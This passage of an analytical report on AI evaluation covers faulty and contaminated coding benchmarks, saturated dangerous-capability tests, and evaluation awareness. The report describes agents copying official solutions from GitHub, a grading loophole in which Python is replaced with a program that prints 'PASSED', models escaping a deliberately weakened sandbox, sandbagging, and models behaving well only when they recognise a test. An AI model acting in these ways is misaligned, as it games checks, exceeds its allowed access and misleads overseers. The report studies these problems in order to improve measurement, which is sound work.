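Long, realistic tasks may be especially prone to this problem. An agent working for hours on a real computer has many more chances to find a fault in the test than a model answering a multiple-choice question. The isolated proof checker in FrontierMath Erdős shows that designers can remove many of these chances, but only for work that a program can verify completely.

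Critics question the suite's realism as well as its upper limit. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR used a small and biased sample of people to measure how long the tasks take humans. METR itself had noted that its tasks differ from real work in several ways. They are scored automatically, involve no other agents, and seldom limit resources or punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers.

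That claim is too strong if the question is how fast models are improving. If the tasks overstate every model's time horizon by about the same factor, the estimates are too high but the growth rate is right. But it is uncertain whether that factor has stayed the same, and the suite has also changed. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old suite and the enlarged one. When one model had twice the time horizon of another on the old suite, it tended to have about 2.3 times the horizon on the new one. Joining the two sets of results without an adjustment could therefore make progress look faster than it was. With only seven models, the 2.3 figure could plausibly be anything from 2.0 to 2.6.

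Forecasters depend on this suite, so its limits matter widely. In Costa's sample of 71 measurements of AI progress, 52 came from METR's enlarged suite. The sample isn't a complete record, but it suggests that many seemingly separate data points share the same tasks and faults.

In August 2026, METR still listed the January version as its current suite. Its November 20 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers time horizons and a modelling method called MCI. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

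### Small samples, slow results and subjective grades

Realistic tests can still be worth a high price. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to add safeguards, the accurate safety test was worth 2.65 units and the worn-out one 0.13. If a unit is $1 million, the company should pay up to about $2.5 million more for the accurate test, far more than the $220,000 that Epoch AI spent on its attempts at open problems. But the example assumes that the more expensive test is more accurate, and making a task realistic doesn't guarantee that.

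One problem with long, realistic tests is their small samples. The money for thousands of multiple-choice questions pays for only a few dozen long assignments, so the standard error is larger. Participants spent about 22,600 hours on the laboratory trial, but its main result rests on nine people who finished. Hong and colleagues learned more from intermediate steps than from final success. Designers of other expensive tests can do the same by recording how far each attempt got, if progress on the steps leads to the outcome they care about.

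Realistic tests are also slow. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, partly because people have to review the runs that look like cheating. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and its results came out six months later. Both take too long for outside testers who get a few days with a model before its release. A slow study can still inform a decision to add safeguards to a model that is already released, or show whether a quicker test is a good substitute when testing the next model.

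Subjective grading adds another source of error. Two experts may disagree about the same memo, and a company that grades its own models may favour them without meaning to. Using several independent graders who don't know which system did the work reduces both problems but raises the cost again. Strict rules can ensure that serious errors count. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, according to IBTimes UK. Someone still has to judge whether the rest of the document is any good.

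An evaluator can get the most from an expensive test by using it to check a cheap one. If a model's score on biology questions rises but novices using the model in the laboratory do no better, the questions are a poor basis for decisions about uplift. If the two rise together across several generations of models, evaluators can use the questions between laboratory trials. A single trial with models from one summer is not enough to make this comparison.

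## What happened when SWE-bench Verified was replaced

A harder test isn't always more accurate than the one it replaces. In the best-documented example, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, then withdrew the recommendation in July. Other researchers, including some at the company that built Pro, have since checked both tests.

### How SWE-bench turns repaired bugs into tasks

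Researchers at Princeton University released the original SWE-bench in 2023. They collected issues (bug reports and feature requests) that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects had resolved. Each task gives an AI agent the text of one issue and the project's code from before the fix. The agent writes a change to the code, called a patch, without seeing the tests used to grade it.

Those tests come from the project's own developers. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the problem. Others pass both before and after the original fix, and show whether the agent's patch has broken something else. A patch has to pass every test to count as a success.

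SWE-bench grades agents automatically using tests that developers wrote to confirm one particular fix, so an agent that solves the problem differently can fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tried to remove tasks with this flaw in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three working independently on each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

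### OpenAI's audit of the hardest tasks

By February 2026, the top score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82.

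About 49 of the problems had tests that were too strict. In one, the agent had to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails.

About 26 more problems had tests for features that the task descriptions didn't mention. One of them comes from SymPy, a mathematics library, where the original developers fixed three faults in a function at once. The task describes one of the faults, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven problems had various other defects.

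### How close the top score was to the limit

The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the top score of 80.9%. This explains much of the slowdown. These figures don't mean that most of the benchmark was faulty, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave 59.4% as the faulty share of the whole benchmark.

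But models could score above 83.6%, because they solved some of the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Suppose that all 31 were among the 82 faulty problems, and that a model scoring 80.9% had solved the same ones. It would have solved about 374 of the 418 other problems, or 89%, leaving 44 unsolved. About six points of its score would come from problems that OpenAI considered unfair.

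In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) found the same pattern in other systems. The 30 best public submissions to Verified solved an average of 31% of the tasks whose tests they judged too strict and 88% of the rest. Faulty tasks therefore lowered scores but did not stop every agent, and some agents gained more points from them than others.

### Evidence that models had seen the answers

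A model can pass an unfair test if it learned the answer in training. For example, the tests for one task from the web framework Django require a setting called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had learned about the change in training.

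OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to draw out details. A second model judged how much the answers revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 named the exact class, method and condition in one fix. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task description and its fix from little more than the task's ID.

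These examples are good evidence that all three models had seen at least some of the material. They don't show how many points that exposure added to any model's score. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it doesn't estimate the difference.

### The move to SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that OpenAI recommended instead of SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI built it from 1,865 problems in 41 code repositories, and some of the problems could take a professional engineer days. The public part has 731 problems. Human experts added a list of requirements to each issue and checked the tests (Scale Labs, *SWE-Bench Pro*). To limit contamination, Scale AI used private code from startups and open-source code with licences that it hoped would discourage AI companies from training on it.

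At first, Pro separated models much better than Verified. The best models had scored over 70% on Verified, but none scored above 23.3% on Pro. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, also moved its public dashboard to Pro, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

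Eight months later, the top score on the public tasks was 80.3%. The 57-point rise exaggerates the models' progress because the test conditions also changed. GPT-5 originally scored 23.3% when Scale AI limited it to $2 and 50 turns per task. With 250 turns and no cost limit, it scored 41.8%, so about a third of the rise could have come from loosening the limits. Wombatech, a site that compares coding scores, lists the 80.3% as a developer-reported result for Claude Fable 5 and warns that developers tune their own scaffolds. The best score in Scale Labs' own table, which doesn't include Fable 5, is 61.5%.

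SWE-bench Pro also had many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public set), while engineers reviewing the same 286 judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description called for one space but the hidden test required two.

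### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

A score of 80.3% amounts to 587 solved tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, even a model that solved every sound task must also have passed some broken ones to reach that score. It would have had to pass at least 56 by the agents' count of broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

This can happen because some broken tasks are still solvable. Some tests are too weak and let an incomplete patch pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the public set (about 69 tasks), and the agents chose them in 4.1% (about 30). A test that is too strict may reject some correct patches and accept others, so an agent can pass by guessing a detail the task leaves out, following conventions in the surrounding code, or remembering the official fix.

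Agents can also look up the answers. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 points on the public set.

This copying had already led the analytics firm Artificial Analysis to remove Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026 and use DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, instead. With that one test replaced, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73, according to The Decoder.

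### Scale AI's reply and repair

Scale AI accepted OpenAI's criticism of Verified. In *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate* (Sawers, 2026), Bing Liu, Scale AI's head of research, said the same problems had been "core motivations" for building Pro. Yu Su of Ohio State University added that every benchmark has a shelf life and that turnover reflects the field's progress. Su's point describes saturation well, but it doesn't apply to faulty tests, which Pro had from the start.

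Scale AI responded most fully to the faults in Pro in October 2026, when it released a corrected version with Reflection AI, another AI company. Dan and colleagues, who wrote the paper on it, repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. If an instruction left out something the tests checked, they usually added it to the instruction. They never rewrote a test to match an instruction, because a looser test might measure something else. To check these repairs, an engineer who hadn't seen the original task solved the new version from the text alone, and they kept the repair only if that solution passed.

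They also made cheating harder. The old software ran the tests on the same virtual machine the agent had just used, so an agent could get full marks by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED". The new version grades each patch on a fresh machine. It also blocks internet access, except for the connection to the model. When agents had internet access, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of 642 runs.

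The corrected test is saturated. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. Dan and colleagues selected 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these don't separate the top four systems. The researchers argue that the full set is still useful for comparing cheaper models and for noticing when an update makes an agent worse. That is reasonable, but OpenAI had recommended Pro for a different purpose.

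### How AI agents audit test items

Engineers needed months to check Verified, but AI agents now do much of the search for faults. In OpenAI's audit of Pro, the agents could run the tests, read the surrounding code and study failed attempts, which helps them tell an unfair requirement from one that a programmer could work out from the rest of the project. Where the agents identified a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases.

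Dan and colleagues used agents to look for faulty tasks in two ways. First, an agent compared each task's instruction with its tests and official fix. Then four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, and a language model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. The second method found 39 faulty tasks that the first had missed.

The agents also raised false alarms. Dan and colleagues' two audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking them, or about two hours per task. The engineers left 43 of the tasks unchanged. The agents were wrong most often when they claimed that an instruction gave away the solution. Terminal-Bench also has people check an automated auditor's work. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how the auditor collects evidence and proposes repairs, which the maintainers review before they release a new version.

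Aggarwal and Hu measured an AI audit's error rate. They used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to check, from each task's description and tests, whether every reasonable fix would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models flagged it. On 206 tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of the faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags on Verified by running code. Opus 5.5 loosened the tests on the flagged tasks, and they regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests. 61% passed. A looser test will let more patches through even if nothing was wrong with the old one, so they also made the model loosen the tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, only 29% of the failed patches passed. If every patch that passed were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks,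 and 28 would change rank. Those gains are upper limits, because some of the patches may be wrong in ways the looser tests miss.

### How far to trust the audits

OpenAI had something to gain from both audits. The Decoder pointed out in February that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open-source models. OpenAI's agent had also done badly on Pro, where Artificial Analysis gave it 31 points, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. But OpenAI had created Verified, and it published evidence of contamination in its own model.

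Independent checks are therefore a better basis for judging the result than OpenAI's motives. The table compares the main estimates for the full sets of public tasks. The 26% in the last row is calculated from Dan and colleagues' counts and excludes repairs to the grading software.

| Who checked | Benchmark | Faults counted | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | Verified | Tests too strict | 23% |
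| Two AI judges | Pro | Tests too strict | 35% |
| AI agents and a researcher | Pro | Any serious fault | 27% |
| Five engineers per task | Pro | Any serious fault | 34% |
| Scale AI's repair team | Pro | Unstated requirements, contradictions or weak tests | 26% |

The checks used different definitions, but they all found faults in at least a quarter of Pro, so OpenAI's estimate is credible. Pro also seems to have had a larger share of strict tests than Verified, the benchmark it was meant to improve on. That comparison is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks they knew to be sound, so they couldn't measure how often their judges wrongly flagged Pro tasks.

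OpenAI's audits probably missed many faults. On Verified, the engineers looked only at problems that o3 often failed, so they were unlikely to find tests that are too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite another project, SWE-ABS, that wrote stronger tests for Verified and rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions. Scores on Verified were therefore too low on some tasks and too high on others, and adding back the 16.4% would not correct them. On Pro, the engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that had passed the filter.

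Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's decisions. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticizes the company for publishing its findings without saying which tasks it had judged faulty. With that information, other researchers could have recalculated old scores using only the sound tasks.

Moving to Pro improved measurement for a while. It gave the leading models harder and longer tasks in more programming languages, at a time when their scores on Verified were bunched together. But Pro's faults and leaks made later scores hard to interpret. DeepSWE may be a better replacement. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score the quality of each task's tests, and kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks but only 461 of Pro's 731. This is only early evidence in DeepSWE's favour, because it comes from a single audit done to select material for a new benchmark.

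### What developers report now

Developers haven't settled on a successor. Dan and colleagues wrote in October that model releases and leaderboards still widely reported SWE-bench Pro scores, three months after OpenAI's retraction. Epoch AI still publishes results for Verified and runs it without network access to prevent cheating.

Some companies add warnings to their scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the SWE-bench Pro result with a note about evidence of memorisation, according to Ganhotra. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its checks had flagged possible memorisation in some problems from Verified and Pro.

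Companies also report more results from their own private tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't explain how it had chosen or checked the tasks. The coding company Cursor likewise promoted its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own CursorBench. Engineers found the faults in Verified and Pro by examining individual tasks, which outsiders can't do with these private tests.

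## Whether safety tests should be dropped when they can no longer rule out danger

In February 2026, the month OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic was still using 45 of the benchmark's harder tasks to check whether a new model might be dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model solved 21.24 of them on average, just under the limit of 22.5. A buyer choosing between leading models would learn little from that score, but a safety team could still use it to show that the model was below the limit.

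### What success and failure show

To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, evaluators give it a rule-out test, an easier task that any model with the ability could do. Suppose a novice can't make a certain virus without help in planning how to assemble its DNA. If a model can't produce a workable plan, it can't guide the novice through the whole process. But a model that produces a workable plan might still fail at one of the many other steps, so passing shows only that this test can't rule out danger. To show that a model does have the ability, evaluators need a harder rule-in test. Anthropic uses both kinds, but mostly rule-out tests.

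Once every new model scores too high for a safety test to rule out danger, evaluators lose little information about those models by dropping the test. But the company still needs other evidence to decide whether to add safeguards, a decision it doesn't face when every model does well on a mathematics benchmark.

A model's failure on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the model did its best. A model might refuse a task because of its safety training, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. To deal with refusals, Anthropic also tests versions of the model without safety training, and for many of these tests it reports the highest score any version achieved.

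Faulty items can also undermine a rule-out test, because they usually lower scores, and a lower score makes a model look safer. If three of the 45 SWE-bench tasks were impossible, Opus 4.6 would have solved 21.24 of the remaining 42, or 50.6%, and crossed the 50% limit. Anthropic had kept only tasks that it considered valid, but OpenAI's audit found serious faults in most of the Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed. Crossing the limit would have changed little in this case, because Anthropic had already adopted the security measures that it would have required.

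### The tests that Opus 4.6 outgrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's safeguards to its abilities. Two thresholds mattered most for Opus 4.6. A model would cross the AI research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. It would cross the weapons threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table shows how Opus 4.6 did on some of the tests.

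| Test | Limit for ruling danger out | Opus 4.6 | Still rules danger out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks | 22.5 solved | 21.24 | Yes, narrowly |
| Speeding up low-level machine-learning code | 100 times faster | 190 times at best, or 427 with an experimental scaffold | No |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version | Expert's error of 5.3 | Error of 5.86 | Yes |
| Six short tasks in computational biology | A lower limit for each task | Passed all six | No |
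| Helping experts write a protocol for a difficult virus | 1.8 critical failures | 6.6 | Yes |

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests of AI research ability were saturated and said it would discontinue the suite that includes the speed and forecasting tasks. Its automated biology tests for the weapons threshold were also largely saturated, and it had already omitted those saturated by the previous model, Opus 4.5.

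The speed task shows how much a result can depend on the scaffold. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6's best result was equivalent to about a day of expert work with the standard scaffold and more than a week with the experimental one. A safety team that tried only the standard scaffold would have underestimated the model.

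Opus 4.6 also saturated Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. It solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, under a rule that counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. A model with a 15% chance of success on each attempt would score about 99% under this rule. This scoring suits a test meant to rule out danger, because a real attacker can also keep trying, but it makes the test saturate sooner. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber risk, and it said that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress in this area.

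For biology, the company relied mainly on experts and uplift studies. More than a dozen experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. They generally found it useful for summarising research and brainstorming, but it did not consistently produce new ideas. In a trial of creative biology, people with the model did about twice as well as people without it, although the judges generally did not consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

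The virus-protocol trial gave the clearest reassurance, because participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, far above the limit of 1.8. It is much weaker evidence about whether models are improving. Participants averaged 8.4 critical failures when given two days with Opus 4, 6.6 with three days on Opus 4.6, and 5.6 with four days on Opus 4.5. The extra time alone could explain those differences.

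### A survey of 16 employees

Most of the automated tests were saturated, so Anthropic based its decision about AI research primarily on a survey of 16 technical employees. It asked them whether better scaffolds and tools could probably turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed this.

At first, eleven of the employees said replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five in the last two groups, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. The company reported that all five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

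METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. One of the five employees never directly answered the question in the follow-up, so METR considered the phrase "none of the participants" inaccurate. In addition, the lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen employees who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1%.

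Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested danger, so the follow-ups could only lower the count. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. It also criticised the survey's wording, which asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", and doubted that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied partly on its own tests and partly on months of people using the model without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Evidence from use exists only after release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the company's original report.

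Anthropic could veto the review under its agreement with METR, but the review appeared without redactions. Anthropic itself described the case for ruling out the threshold as more tenuous than for any earlier model.

### How Anthropic judged later models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 therefore addresses somewhat different questions from the February card. In it, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known weapons but not novel ones. Anthropic also judges that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers, and that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

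Measuring the pace answers one of METR's objections, that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. But someone still has to estimate how much of the pace is due to AI. In November, Anthropic decided that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't cross the AI research threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes this, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That estimate is too uncertain to settle whether there was a doubling.

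Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross the threshold for novel weapons, but complains that nobody knows what result would have crossed it. In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Unless Anthropic fixes a limit in advance, it could treat the low feasibility scores as decisive this year and find another reason for reassurance next year.

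Outside testing was limited too. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release and tested it on five tasks. METR focused on AI research ability and didn't try to verify whether the model met any of Anthropic's thresholds. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the company had tested the 5.2 models for longer and with new kinds of evaluation.

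Anthropic can also assess a new model by comparing it with a stronger one it has already assessed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic notes that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own). This saves work, but a model that is weaker overall can be stronger at one dangerous skill. The conclusion also depends on the earlier assessment. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", so a judgement based on the old rating would need to be reviewed.

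### Harder tests, experts and uplift studies

The most direct response to a saturated safety test is to build a harder one. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a simulated network that an attacker has to work through in 32 steps. The simulation is much closer to a real attack than a set of separate puzzles, and evaluators can record how far each attempt gets. But AI completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and later in 6 of 10, so the test can't rule out the ability to attack a network of that kind.

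Ten attempts also give imprecise results. The 95% interval runs from 7% to 65% for 3 successes and from 26% to 88% for 6. If a model failed all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, which is enough for an attacker who can try again. Success on a harder test can also overstate the danger if the simulated network has weaker defences than a real one.

Experts can judge work that no program can grade, and they can change their approach when they notice a weakness. Evaluators who rely on them assume that the experts know what a real attacker would need and have had enough time with the model to find its best performance. Anthropic acknowledges that it has limited understanding of the people who might misuse its models, partly because some relevant information is restricted. There are also few experts, so one or two strong opinions can change the result. If the company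 chooses the experts, asks the questions and makes the final decision, outsiders need to see each expert's answers to judge the process.

Uplift studies test the concern more directly, but their results apply only if the participants resemble the people who might cause harm and the task resembles the harmful one. A study can find little uplift because its participants use the model badly, because there are too few of them, or because it ends too soon. The biology laboratory trial could not reliably detect even a large effect. Finding no significant uplift therefore doesn't rule out danger, and evaluators should instead look at the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty interval.

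### Safeguards without proof of danger

A company can also stop trying to prove that a model is below a threshold and apply the safeguards anyway. OpenAI has done this when it couldn't rule out its High or Critical level. Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4.6. It judged that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold, but still prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy required for models that had. It had promised such reports for all models more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance wouldn't depend on difficult and subjective judgements.

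Precaution works best when the safeguards are ready and take relatively little extra work to apply. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic already had the required security in place, so the main extra work was writing the report. But for the next AI research threshold, Anthropic expected to need much stronger safeguards and hadn't worked out the details, so it couldn't yet apply them as a precaution.

Safeguards limit what users can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two models are the same underlying system and that strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards block most biology research tasks. In early testing, they blocked about 55% fewer requests than the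 previous version's safeguards, and Anthropic says they are just as robust. If they are, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

The approach also makes safety depend on the safeguards, which themselves need testing. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5, which is reassuring only if the testers searched as hard as a determined attacker would. Safeguards that screen users' requests also do little about a model that causes harm on its own initiative, for example while the company uses it internally.

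Once a company has decided to apply the safeguards for a given level of danger regardless of the test result, it no longer needs the test for ruling out that level, but it does need to test for the next level up and check that the safeguards work.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of behaviour, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. A model could behave well in every test it recognises and badly in use, just as a driver can keep a clean record by slowing down only near speed cameras.

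Models' awareness of being tested can increase during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% in one OpenAI training run. Most such figures are based on what models write in their reasoning or answers, so they miss awareness that a model doesn't express. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 voiced awareness less than Opus 4.5 but could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. He agrees with Anthropic that this wasn't yet distorting the results much.

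Mowshowitz also predicted that later Opus models would get better at recognising tests but mention it less often. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which belong to a different line of models, have so far said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

In one test that shows the difficulty, Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. The models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. The table shows how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox, according to Help Net Security.

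| Model | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, but it could have two causes. Mythos 5.2 may be more willing to respect limits, or it may recognise the test more often. If a model recognises a share *q* of the tasks as tests and always behaves well on those, its rate of escape on the rest is

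observed rate / (1 − *q*)

The observed escape rate was 3.1%. If the model recognised half of the tasks as tests and never escaped in those, it would have escaped in 6.2% of the others. If it recognised 90%, it would have escaped in 31% of the others. Awareness alone could explain the whole fall from 39% only if Mythos 5.2 recognised about 92% of the tasks. That would be surprising in ordinary conversations, but less so in tasks that share the same artificial set-up.

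Opus 5.5 scored almost the same as Mythos 5.2 while voicing less suspicion that it was being tested, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. The 0.2-point gap between them is well within the margin of error. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Opus 5.5 could have recognised the tests without saying so.

Researchers can look inside a model for unspoken awareness that it is being tested. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated its behavioural tests while suppressing the internal representations it had linked to this awareness. If a model behaves much worse with these representations suppressed, the ordinary test overstated its safety. The method assumes that researchers have found the right representations and that suppressing them doesn't cause other damage that changes the model's behaviour.

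### Automated audits and evidence from real use

Anthropic's broadest test of behaviour is an automated audit, in which AI runs a model through simulated situations and evaluates what the model does. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the audit of Opus 5.5 had about 2,000 scenarios and that the model did better than other recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Opus 5.5 tried to exceed its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 (Mynavi News, *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減*, 2026). All the confirmed attempts were minor, and the model reported them itself.

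This kind of audit covers far more situations than human testers could, and Anthropic can run it on each new model. But the 85% figure comes from comparing models within the audit. It would apply to real use only if the scenarios resembled real situations and the models behaved the same way in both.

Audits are particularly likely to miss rare misbehaviour. In the earlier review of its cyber evaluations, Anthropic found unauthorised access to real systems in about one run in 23,500. If misbehaviour were that rare in an audit, 2,000 scenarios would have only about an 8% chance of including at least one case, and a 95% chance would require about 70,000 scenarios. Auditors therefore design scenarios that make misbehaviour more likely, as the weakened sandbox did, but the resulting rates don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

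Those incidents are also the best available check on Anthropic's predictions. The company raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low after finding them. They happened in evaluations, so they don't measure behaviour after release, but they show that models can do things in real systems that a favourable assessment didn't prevent.

Using AI to run an audit creates another risk. Anthropic, often under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to find faults in the software that tested it, and acknowledged that a model with bad aims could interfere with its own evaluation. It didn't consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no sign of such aims. But that finding came from the evaluations, so it offers limited independent reassurance. AI can also help testers. For example, an automated analysis showed that Opus 4.6 had broken the rules in two parts of the speed task.

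Evaluators can make tests more realistic by building them from records of actual use, for example by having a new model continue real conversations, taken with permission and stripped of personal details. The model then has fewer clues that it is in a test, and common faults should appear at roughly their natural rate. But old conversations show how people used an earlier model, so they can't show what users will try with new abilities, and they are likely to contain few examples of rare, serious misuse.

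For Opus 4.6, Anthropic studied reports from employees who had tried the model and data from outside users who had agreed to join a pilot. For Opus 5.5, it added scenarios modelled on real incidents, as well as longer tasks and impossible ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) acknowledges that this wider testing still has limits. A scenario based on last summer's break-in is good for checking whether a model would repeat it, but less useful for finding new kinds of failure.

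The pilot did help show which problems carried over from training. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes switched repeatedly between two answers to a problem and appeared distressed, often because the training data rewarded a wrong answer. Anthropic didn't see this behaviour in ordinary pilot use, so an evaluator who looked only at training records would have overestimated the problem. However, a short pilot with willing users could miss behaviour that appears only after a wider release.

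### Uses for an old safety test

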